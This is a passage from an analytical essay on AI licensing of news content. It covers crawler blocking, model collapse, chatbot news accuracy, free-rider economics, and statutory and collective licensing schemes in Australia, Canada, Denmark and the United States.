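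That is an exaggeration if one company has to pay most of the $20 billion. Spread over five years, OpenAI's computing budget would be $150 billion a year. The full $20 billion would add about 13 percent to that, and a quarter of it would add about 3 percent. Still, Shah is surely right that computing is a much bigger obstacle than licences for anyone trying to build a leading model.

Smaller developers are at greater risk, though much depends on how the fee is calculated. A flat fee of $50 million would be trivial for OpenAI but could bankrupt a startup. A fee of 3 percent of revenue would cost a startup with $10 million in revenue only $300,000. The department's filing doesn't compare these arrangements or address Radsch's point that small AI companies may want licensed content because they can't afford to be sued.

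The department's worry about old media companies is easier to support, since most of the money from direct deals already goes to famous publishers. Shah answers that the music societies ASCAP and BMI pay individual creators as well as large companies. Matthew Sag's calculation of 50 cents per claimant suggests that paying individuals for training data would be much harder. Kupferschmid (2026) defends licensing more broadly on behalf of the Copyright Alliance in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*.

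Judges don't have to follow the department. Ross brought the filing to the Third Circuit's attention, and Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost later that month. Ross's loss is weak evidence of how Stein will rule, because the department was writing about large language models. The department's support may well make AI companies more confident and lead them to offer less. The administration is open to some licensing, and has encouraged Congress to consider collective systems for rightsholders without deciding when AI companies would need a licence.

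## Whether unpaid use degrades AI systems themselves

Radsch and Montoya argue that AI companies will eventually harm their own products by not paying publishers. Their argument is a chain of five stages:

1. AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites.
2. Publishers earn less.
3. Publishers produce less original work.
4. AI companies have poorer material for training and retrieval.
5. AI systems give worse answers.

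The Open Markets Institute calls the final stage "sloppification", a "slow but accelerating degradation" of AI output as the supply of good human work dries up. The forecast requires each stage to follow from the one before. If each of the four steps had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 41 percent chance.

AI summaries clearly reduce clicks, and People Inc.'s advertising revenue fell along with its visits. The evidence for the later steps is much more mixed.

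### Whether publishers produce less when they earn less

Radsch reported in 2024 that American journalism had lost nearly 3,000 jobs in a year. Most of these cuts probably came before AI Overviews had many users, so AI summaries can't have caused them. The cuts suggest that publishers reduce staff when their income falls, whatever the cause.

Zhao and Berman looked for early responses to ChatGPT at 30 newspaper publishers. Between November 2022 and May 2024, editorial and content jobs made up a growing share of the publishers' new job postings. The newspapers didn't publish more text, but interactive elements on their pages increased by 68.1 percent relative to retail websites, perhaps because chatbots can't easily reproduce them.

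These findings are reassuring only about the early period, because the data end in the month Google launched AI Overviews. Job postings measure hiring rather than layoffs. The typical newspaper in the sample also had about 3.6 million visits a day, so a local weekly might have responded differently.

The history of digital piracy also gives reason to doubt that lower income always means fewer new works. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, recalls that piracy once threatened the music, film and book industries, yet the number of new works rose enormously because creating and distributing them became much cheaper.

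AI can lower costs too. In one experiment that Peukert cites, it cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by about 40 percent. But this helps a newspaper less than a novelist. A reporter who spends four hours at a school board meeting and two hours writing the story would save 48 minutes, or 13 percent of the total time.

### Creators who withhold their work

Creators may also produce less because they object to how AI companies use their work. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) stud ​ied Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In August 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train commercial AI. The study compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with others on the site.

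The photographers in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40 percent fewer pictures a month. Professionals and the more successful photographers reacted most strongly. New uploads across all affected users were also about 30 percent less novel. By a rough calculation, opening the whole catalogue to commercial AI would have halved the rate of new uploads.

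This is the best evidence that unpaid AI use reduces the supply of new work, but it doesn't test whether income affects output, because most Unsplash photographers were already giving their pictures away. Their activity on Instagram didn't fall, so they seem to have stopped contributing to Unsplash rather than stopped taking photographs. An AI company that relied on Unsplash would still have less new material.

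Peukert and colleagues also cite a study of the art site DeviantArt, where contributors published 22 percent less after the site added an AI image generator. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared. Peukert warns that AI may deplete its own supply of future training data, since people who ask a chatbot no longer post a public question for someone to answer. But lost income had little to do with the decline on Stack Overflow, because its contributors answered for free.

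In the European Parliament study, Peukert separates the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying a newspaper now for its 2015 articles can't cause it to write more of them. Payment matters for new works because creators decide what to make next by comparing its cost with what they expect to earn. If a publisher expects AI companies to take next year's reporting for free, it has less reason to fund that reporting.

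In the Brookings essay, Radsch calls this the "economic formalization" of content cannibalization and counts the study among three independent bodies that reached the same diagnosis. The study supports the economic logic, but its claim that creators reduce output when they learn of AI training probably depends heavily on the Unsplash study. Peukert led both, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

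### Websites that close to AI crawlers

A publisher can keep producing work but withhold it from AI companies. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, call this "defensive enclosure" and say the most valuable content is the most likely to end up behind barriers.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) at the Data Provenance Initiative measured how quickly websites were restricting crawlers by auditing 14,000 web domains that supply three public training datasets. In the year to April 2024, websites used robots.txt files to close off at least 5 percent of the text in C4, one of these datasets, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4, although most crawlers don't follow such terms.

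News sites added restrictions fastest. Among the largest sources, restrictions covered nearly 45 percent of news text, up from 3 percent a year earlier. These figures count a site as restricted if it blocks any one of several AI organisations, so they overstate the restrictions most of those organisations faced. Websites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of the text in C4's main sources, but had blocked Meta's from only 4.1 percent.

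Most of the web remains open to AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 percent of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in late summer 2025, while 6.5 percent blocked the OpenAI bot that opens pages for users.

It also matters which sites block AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 sites known for misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23 percent in September 2023.

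Suppose a crawler starts with 100 reputable sites and 20 misinformation sites. If it obeyed restrictions at those rates, it could read 40 reputable sites and 18 misinformation sites. The ratio of reputable to misinformation sites would fall from 5:1 to about 2:1. This is the worst case, because a site that blocks one company's crawler may allow another's.

Closure therefore gives AI companies poorer data even if no publisher reduces its output. But the effect is smaller than it looks from the percentages. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and closing a site today doesn't delete the copies companies already have. Some crawlers also ignore robots.txt. Many publishers close their sites to sell access, so an AI company can often pay to get the material back.

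### How much of the web AI now writes

AI companies also face a growing amount of AI-written text on the sites that stay open. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022.

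Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues corrected for them. They ran their detectors on pages written when hardly anyone could have used AI, to find out how often the software wrongly flags human text. They estimated how often it misses AI text from labelled examples.

The share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the faster rate continued, half of all pages would have AI text by late 2029. Graphite, a marketing company whose work Visokay and colleagues discuss, found that the AI share of newly published English articles stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be true because the share among all pages can keep rising until it reaches the share among new ones.

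AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to most. It appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in this top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, and on 27.5 percent in the least connected group. The figure was 5.8 percent for government sites and 29.5 percent for .com sites. An AI company can therefore avoid much of this text by choosing its sources carefully.

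Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found AI use in about 9 percent, mostly at small local outlets. That isn't necessarily bad for AI systems, because if a reporter attends a meeting and uses a chatbot to tidy the prose, the article still contains new facts.

The spread of AI text is also mostly separate from the licensing dispute. People write with AI because it is cheap, and a roofing company could still fill its website with chatbot text if AI companies paid newspapers for their work.

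### What happens when models train on their own output

Researchers worry about this text because of model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. The simplest example is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which two numbers describe, the mean (its centre) and the variance (a measure of its spread).

Suppose a very simple "model" consists of those two numbers, estimated from N real measurements. In the next round, the model generates N artificial measurements, and the two numbers are estimated again from these alone.

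The estimated variance is the average squared distance between the measurements and their own mean. A set of measurements is always at least as close to its own mean as to the true one, so the estimate comes out slightly low on average. The shortfall is 1/N of the variance. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/N), and after t rounds the fraction left is:

(1 − 1/N)^t

With N = 100, an average of about 37 percent of the original variance (0.99^100) would remain after 100 rounds. A few runs with a large variance pull that average up, and in a typical run only about 13 percent would remain.

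Rare values disappear first. A value at least three standard deviations from the mean initially has a chance of about 1 in 370. If the variance fell to 37 percent of its original level and the mean stayed the same, the chance of a value that far from the mean would fall to about 1 in 1.4 million. Similarly, a language model might lose a small town's history or a language with few speakers while keeping the most common facts and phrases.

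### Why keeping the original data helps

The result changes if the model keeps all its old measurements, including the real ones, and adds the artificial ones to them. The new measurements make up half of the pool in round 2 but only a tenth in round 10. The expected loss in round k is 1/(N × k²) of the variance. Because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, the total expected loss stays below about 1.64/N of the original variance, however many rounds there are.

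| Measurements per round (N) | Expected variance left after 100 rounds, old data discarded | Expected variance left after 100 rounds, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.8% |

Recent research on more complicated cases mostly agrees. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a normal distribution collapses when artificial data completely replace the real data, and argues that keeping even 1 percent of the real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with artificial data alone, and that accumulating real data reduces it.

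*Context Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic (machine-generated) data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a collapsed model as one that does significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition without losing nearly all its variety, and could still be better than last year's model.

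Experiments with language models suggest that the effect of training on synthetic text depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of large-scale training. Models trained on a mixture of natural text and AI paraphrases of existing text didn't get worse, but AI-written textbook-style material produced patterns like those of model collapse. These results don't establish what would happen over many rounds.

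Developers can also change how they train models. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began when training ignored the words they already predicted with high confidence. But *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels for it. A company that scrapes the open web often has none of these advantages.

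Model collapse is therefore a real problem but a poor basis for the institute's forecast. The worst results occur only if AI companies throw away the human text they already have, which they have no reason to do. If newspapers closed, a model could still learn good English from their archives, but it would lack whatever their reporters would have found out next.

### Why rising test scores say little about news

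AI systems have improved quickly while publishers have lost visits. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models' scores kept rising through 2026.

These results show no sign of general sloppification. They don't rule it out, since the institute predicts a decline that starts slowly and speeds up later. Progress might also have been even faster with better data. But anyone who expects a general decline has to explain why AI has improved so far.

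Synthetic data probably contributed to the improvement, particularly in mathematics and programming. Developers can automatically run the programs a model writes or check its proofs, then train on the correct ones. *SynthSentry* cites research in which synthetic data kept improving models when such a check was available. This may be why models became much better at programming even as Stack Overflow declined.

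News is different because a model can't work out by reasoning how a school board voted last night, and no program can check its answer unless someone has recorded the result. A model can therefore improve rapidly on the tests in Epoch's index while its answers about a particular town get worse.

### How accurately chatbots answer questions about news

One of the largest tests is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU is an association of public broadcasters, and journalists from 22 of them judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time*, 45 percent of about 3,000 answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant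 issues in 76 percent of its answers.

Other groups have used different questions and definitions of failure:

| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | February 2025 | A significant issue of any kind | More than 50% |
| EBU and BBC | October 2025 | A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| NewsGuard | August 2024 | Repeating a false claim | 18% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | Repeating a false claim | 35% |
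| Forum AI | May 2026 | A factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | Not fully debunking a foreign state's false claim | About 25% |

The BBC's figure comes from DW, and Forum AI's from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Only the paired rows for the broadcasters and for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, suggest a trend. The broadcasters found some improvement, while the failure rate NewsGuard measured almost doubled.

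NewsGuard's result is less alarming than it looks. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained access to the live web. The share of false answers rose from 18 to 35 percent, but if all the other answers were correct, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51 to 65 percent.

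NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most useful test for comparing chatbots with ordinary search, because it covered both. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search results did. AI summaries in search engines left claims unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google replied that such questions are rare in normal use, which is fair, since NPR and NewsGuard chose them to be difficult.

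None of these tests measures whether publishers' losses made answers worse. A chatbot can get the news wrong because it misreads a good article, and more reporting wouldn't fix that kind of error. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles correcting the false claims.

There is better evidence that answers depend on the supply of good sources. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Lawfare reports that nearly all the leading chatbots correctly identified the massacre at Bucha in Ukraine as a Russian atrocity, because news outlets had covered it extensively in many languages, but that chatbots do worse in "data voids", subjects on which little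 credible information exists.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve this. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which leading models checked facts poorly even with advanced reasoning and web search. Access to good, curated evidence was the key to improving their fact-checking.

This makes the institute's prediction much more plausible for local news than for AI as a whole. If a town's only newspaper closes, a chatbot may have to rely on a rumour or an old article when someone asks about the school board. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* claims that the top search results for many news questions are already AI rewrites of other AI rewrites. A retrieval system could then treat ten copies of the same mistake as independent sources.

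A direct test would be to ask chatbots about recent events in towns that have lost their newspaper and in similar towns that have kept one. If cannibalization is already damaging AI, the gap in accuracy between the two groups should be large and growing. The tests above mostly use questions about national and international news, which dozens of other outlets still cover when one closes.

### Why AI companies may not protect their own supply

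In the Brookings essay, Radsch argues that AI companies have an interest in keeping the sources of their content in business. Even so, they may not pay those sources without a new law, because each company would bear the full cost of its own payments but share the benefit with the others.

Suppose a regional newspaper needs $1 million a year to keep its reporters, and five AI companies each earn $400,000 a year from answers that depend on its stories. Together they earn $2 million, so keeping the newspaper open is worth it to them as a group. But a company that paid the $1 million alone would lose $600,000.

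If all five shared the cost, each would pay $200,000 and gain $200,000. If one refused, the other four could pay $250,000 each and still gain $150,000, while the one that refused would keep its full $400,000. Every company would therefore prefer to let the others pay, which economists call a free-rider problem. If they all wait for someone else to pay, the newspaper closes and they lose the entire $2 million.

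The question of whether unpaid use degrades AI systems arises only if a company that doesn't pay the publisher can still use its reporting, which is often easy. The company can scrape the articles, buy them from a reseller, or retrieve another site's rewrite, and copyright doesn't protect the facts. An exclusive contract would keep competitors away from the original articles, but they could still get the news once other outlets had repeated it.

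Even a company with no competitors might pay too little. Peukert cites estimates that users gain about ten times as much from AI as the AI industry earns in revenue. If a newspaper's reporting makes answers worth $2 million more to users but earns the AI company only $200,000, the company won't pay $1 million to save the newspaper. Peukert concludes that AI companies will offer too little and creators will ask for too much, because neither side fully considers users' interests.

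AI companies pay some publishers, but mostly for access or legal protection, which a company would want even if it didn't care whether the publisher survived. The fees may keep some newsrooms open, but the companies have little reason to pay the local newspapers whose reporting would be hardest to replace.

The free-rider problem also weakens Radsch's claim that publishers have more bargaining power than they realise. The AI industry may depend on journalism as a whole, but a single newspaper can withhold only its own articles.

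Concentration among AI companies would reduce the free-riding, which is a difficulty for an institute that opposes monopoly. A single dominant company would earn the full $2 million in the example, so it would pay the $1 million itself if the newspaper would otherwise close. Breaking it into five companies would bring the free-rider problem back. But a dominant company could also pay the newspaper barely enough to survive, and it would have no reason to save a newspaper that cost more to run than its reporting earned the company.

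## Collective bargaining and licences set by law

Each AI company may prefer that its competitors pay to keep newspapers in business, so a law that makes them all pay could leave them all better off. This is probably the best argument for the five remedies in the Open Markets Institute's announcement.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who decides | Who gets paid | Flaw it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Every AI company the law covers | The legislature, usually with a body that sets the rate | Every publisher whose work AI systems use | Most publishers earn nothing |
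| Collective licensing and sectoral bargaining | AI companies that sign, or that a law forces to bargain | The publishers' group and the AI companies, sometimes with an arbitrator | Publishers the agreement covers | Small publishers can't negotiate alone |
| Compulsory disclosure | AI companies, which bear the cost of reporting | The legislature | Nobody directly | Hidden prices and uses |
| Attribution with payment | AI companies | The legislature, and whoever designs the tracing method | The sources an answer relied on | Hidden uses |
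| Inclusion of small outlets | Mostly large publishers, which get a smaller share | The legislature or the collective | Local, independent and non-English outlets | Most publishers are outside the market |

None of these measures would stop Microsoft from buying articles in a marketplace that it runs. A rate set by law would give publishers something to fall back on if a marketplace offered too little, but fixing the double bind would require other rules. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that lawmakers should also ban exclusive arrangements, stop the largest companies from tying their products together, and regulate cloud computing as a public utility.

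### What a statutory licence would pay

Under a statutory licence, the law gives AI companies permission to use publishers' work and requires them to pay for it. Radsch compares this to music, where musicians don't have to find out for themselves which radio stations play their songs.

Suppose AI companies earn $50 billion a year and the law sets the fee at 1 percent. The fund gets $500 million. If a small outlet accounts for 0.001 percent of all recorded uses, its share is:

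$50 billion × 1% × 0.001% = $5,000

That wouldn't pay a reporter for long, but it is about 20 times what a local newspaper would earn from 20,000 retrievals a month at Exa's price, and the outlet wouldn't need a lawyer to get it.

News Corp's deal with OpenAI is reportedly worth $50 million a year, a tenth of what the fund would collect from all AI companies. To get the same amount from the fund, News Corp's content would have to account for 10 percent of all recorded uses, and the company would presumably have to give up its separate payments from Meta. A compulsory scheme would therefore cut the income of the publishers with the most political influence.

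This helps explain why Radsch writes in the Brookings essay that the best system would let publishers opt out and make their own deals. It would also let a publisher like The New York Times keep control over how AI companies use its work.

The opt-out's effect on everyone else depends on a detail. Suppose publishers with 40 percent of recorded uses leave the fund and sign private deals worth $300 million a year.

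| Rule for the fund | Left in the fund | Small outlet's share | Total cost to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee stays the same | $500 million | $8,333 | $800 million |
| The fee falls in line with the uses that leave | $300 million | $5,000 | $600 million |
| AI companies deduct what they pay in deals | $200 million | $3,333 | $500 million |

AI companies would push for the last rule, under which every dollar for News Corp comes out of the money for small outlets. The middle rule is fairer, because a small publisher gets the same amount even if a large one leaves.

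The law would also have to define AI revenue. OpenAI's subscriptions are easy to count, but Google earns money from AI Overviews through advertisements on its ordinary results pages. If the fee covered only chatbots, Google would pay very little, even though it probably diverts the most readers.

### How effective bargaining has been in Australia

To support its second remedy, the institute's announcement claims that collective bargaining "has already proven effective in Canada and Australia". The Brookings essay, published about two months later, claims only that the two countries showed collective bargaining laws to be "legislatively viable", which is much easier to defend.

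Australia's 2021 News Media Bargaining Code let the government order a platform to negotiate with publishers and, if they couldn't agree, to accept an arbitrator's choice between the two sides' final offers. The threat of such an order was enough to produce deals. According to PPC Land's *Australia's news tax on Google and Meta* (2026), these were mainly between Google and large companies such as News Corp Australia and Nine Entertainment. Some regional newspapers bargained as a group, but most of the money came from direct deals made under pressure from the law.

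The contracts are confidential, but estimates of what the deals brought publishers usually run from A$200 million to A$250 million a year. That is a lot of money for Australian journalism, and it suggests the code worked well for its first three years.

Meta then announced on March 1, 2024, that it would not renew its deals or sign new ones (Australian Treasury, 2025). A platform could escape the code by removing news from its service. Google said it would keep negotiating, but the government announced a replacement for the code in December 2024, more than a year before the institute called the Australian approach proven.

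The replacement, called the News Bargaining Incentive, became law in August 2026. Reuters' *Australia passes law to levy tech giants* (2026) describes a 2.5 percent charge on a platform's Australian advertising revenue. The charge applies to search and social media companies with more than A$250 million of such revenue, currently Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. They can avoid it by signing deals with at least eight publishers.

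A dollar paid to a large publisher takes A$1.50 off the charge, and a dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one takes off A$2. For a platform with A$1 billion in advertising revenue, the choices look like this:

| What the platform does | Cost to the platform |
|---|---|
| Signs no deals and pays the charge | A$25 million |
| Signs deals only with large publishers | A$16.7 million |
| Signs deals only with small and medium-sized publishers | A$12.5 million |

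No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge, so a platform can't offset all of it by paying only News Corp. Platforms can no longer avoid paying by dropping news either. Stan (2026) points out in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* that the charge applies whether or not a platform carries any news.

The government would prefer deals to collecting any money itself. Daniel Mulino, a Treasury minister, said in an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that the goal was deals of "roughly the same quantum" as under the original code. *Australia’s Draft Levy Would Tax Google A 2.25% Revenue Fee*, a summary on the investment site Rallies, gives an expected total of A$200 million to A$250 million, based on the earlier draft. The law is too new to show whether it will raise that much.

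Meta calls Australia's News Bargaining Incentive (NBI) a discriminatory tax. In AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026), the company says that the charge has "no credible connection to news" and that publishers post on its platforms voluntarily because they benefit from the traffic. The first point is accurate, because a platform owes the charge even if it carries no news. That makes the charge closer to a tax than to a price for content, and the government designed it that way because Meta had avoided paying for content.

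AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that the Australian law leaves out AI companies, which is the most important fact about it for AI licensing. Google pays because of its advertising revenue, while OpenAI owes nothing. The law's generous deductions would also work poorly for an AI fund. In the $500 million example, $300 million in private deals would cancel $450 million of the fee at the rate for large publishers, leaving $50 million, of which the small outlet would get $833.

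### What happened in Canada

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required Google and Meta to pay for links to news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a collective divides among publishers largely according to how many journalists they employ. Meta instead removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. The block was still in place more than three years later, according to Murray (2026) in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*.

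Canadian publishers therefore gained payments from Google but lost their Facebook readers and any payment from Meta. Whether they were better off overall varies by publisher. A newspaper that relied on Facebook to reach its town could easily have lost more advertising revenue than it received from Google.

Canada's Online News Act is now in doubt. In August 2026, the head of the publishers' association News Media Canada saw "zero evidence" that the government was backing away from it, according to Legree's *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift* (2026). By November there was some evidence, as Marc Miller, the culture minister, had said that the Act and a related law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped", according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026).

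That month, the news outlet Politico reported that Ottawa had come close to exempting Meta before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Miller refused to discuss the talks with Meta, calling them confidential, according to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says* (2026). The union Unifor objected to any exemption in a December 2 letter to Miller, according to its *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026).

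Meta's Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, told Politico that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year and that trade talks would "very likely" settle the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, considers the remark a pressure tactic and doubts Meta will ever allow links it has to pay for.

The Canadian government has also started paying for more journalism itself. Geist (2026) calculates in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that the 2026 budget contains about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed support for culture and news, including about C$500 million in tax credits for employing journalists. Geist, a longtime critic of the Online News Act, concludes that the government has largely given up on making technology companies pay.

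The institute's claim is therefore partly right about Australia and mostly wrong about Canada. Laws in both countries led Google to pay for news, which it depends on for its search results. Neither law kept Meta paying, because Meta could do without news. An AI company probably needs news less than Google does but more than Meta does. OpenAI could leave Canadian newspapers out of ChatGPT's answers, but users who asked about last night's vote would notice. Removing those newspapers' old articles from a trained model would be more difficult, so a fee for training would be harder to avoid than a fee for retrieval.

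The other lesson is that licence fees set by law can bring trade pressure from the United States, because most AI companies are American and a Canadian or European fee would fall mainly on them. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that the threat of American retaliation alone was already weakening European technology rules. The interviewer doubted that the threats had affected trade policy much, and noted that the Australian and Canadian laws had survived. Later reports from Ottawa fit Radsch's view better.

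### Collectives that publishers have set up themselves

Publishers can license their work together without a new law, as long as an AI company is willing to buy. Peukert lists several existing collective licences for AI, including one from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and one from VG WORT in Germany.

The Internet Licensing Collective is the newest large attempt at collective bargaining. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes it as a nonprofit led by publishers. It began in September 2025 as the RSL Collective and had no active licence at the time. The name came from Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website state its terms in a form crawlers can read. *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (Seyfferth, 2026) puts the collective's membership at more than 3,000 media brands.

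Its agreement with Yahoo, announced in November 2026, covers Yahoo's AI search engine Scout. Guaglione explains how it works:

1. Yahoo pays one fee for access to everything in the collective. The fee rises and falls with revenue.
2. The collective records how Scout uses each publisher's content, for example to check a fact or to display a passage in an answer.
3. It gives more weight to heavier uses, and also considers whether Scout credits the publisher.
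4. It divides the money accordingly.

Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, would not tell Guaglione how much Yahoo pays. The amount matters because the collective has so many members that a fee of $3 million a year would average only $1,000 per brand. Leeds argues that linking the fee to revenue lets new AI companies buy licences cheaply while making successful ones pay more, which is a good answer to the worry that licensing favours rich buyers.

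Mather Economics has estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. On revenue of $50 billion, that would be $7.5 billion to $17.5 billion, and an outlet with 0.001 percent of uses would get $75,000 to $175,000. Mather is an analytics consultancy for publishers, and its model is based on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has joined. Yahoo's fee is undisclosed, but if it becomes public, it will be better evidence of what a buyer will accept.

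British publishers have been more cautious. The coalition SPUR, whose founders include the BBC, the Financial Times and The Guardian, does not license anything itself. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, notes that SPUR's members remain free to make their own deals. Some publishers are also trying contract law. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes website terms that allow crawling only for search. Publishers plan to invoice AI companies that break those terms, and to sue if they don't pay. Their claims depend on the terms being a binding contract, and a court may doubt that a company agrees to them when its crawler fetches a page.

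Denmark has gone furthest in bargaining as a bloc. Almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through DPCMO, an organisation founded in 2021. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets in their results, although it still disagrees with Google about the final price. It also has a deal with ProRata for a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content.

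DPCMO has no deal with OpenAI. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who used to work at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. OpenAI can't do that in Denmark while publishers negotiate together, so it has to deal with all of them or none. DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn in February 2026.

Denmark's experience shows that publishers in a small country have limited leverage even when they bargain together. If they withhold their work, OpenAI's answers get worse in Danish, which has about six million speakers, and that may cost the company less than a licence would. A collective of English-language publishers could do much more damage by refusing, but it would have far more members to keep together, and any one of them could profit by leaving and selling its articles alone.

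### The antitrust obstacle in the United States

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, also constrains American publishers because it prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices. If a hundred newspapers jointly demanded one cent per article from OpenAI and agreed that nobody would sell for less, they could face a price-fixing case. A joint decision to block OpenAI's crawlers until it paid could be an illegal boycott. The law can therefore penalise hundreds of small sellers for acting together while allowing one very large buyer to negotiate with each separately.

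The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let publishers bargain together without breaking antitrust law, but Congress never passed it. Radsch also mentioned attempts in California and Oregon, and suggested to The Capitol Forum that states could remove the antitrust risk. However, a state can't simply waive federal law. The Supreme Court lets states replace competition with regulation only if they have a clear policy of doing so and actively supervise the private companies' conduct. Oregon would probably need an agency to review the prices, as well as a law that permits the talks.

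A collective faces less antitrust risk if its members can also license their work individually. In 1979, the Supreme Court ruled that the blanket music licences of BMI and ASCAP were not automatically illegal price fixing, partly because no songwriter could sell a blanket licence alone. Songwriters also remained free to license their own songs directly. The Internet Licensing Collective has a similar design, since its members can withdraw content or refuse a particular AI company. However, this freedom weakens the collective's bargaining position, because an AI company can try to buy the most valuable members' work separately.

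Extended collective licensing would be stronger. Under this system, which Nordic countries have used for decades, a body that represents most publishers in a field can license the work of every publisher in that field except those that opt out. An AI company can then license all this work from one seller, and a small newspaper is covered even if its editor doesn't know about the system. It requires a law, which in the United States Congress would have to pass.

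### Disclosure, tracing and small outlets

The three remaining remedies mostly make a fund or a collective work better. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that disclosure should cover what AI companies train on, which sources they retrieve for answers, and who operates each crawler. The last requirement, which Radsch calls "know your bot" legislation, is the easiest to justify because a publisher can't charge or block a crawler it doesn't recognise.

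British news organisations have backed a law against deceptive scraping bots, following a similar effort in New York State (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*). Radsch would go further and ban resellers from bypassing publishers' restrictions. Laws could also require bots to obey robots.txt, which would settle the argument over whether ChatGPT's page-fetching bot has to.

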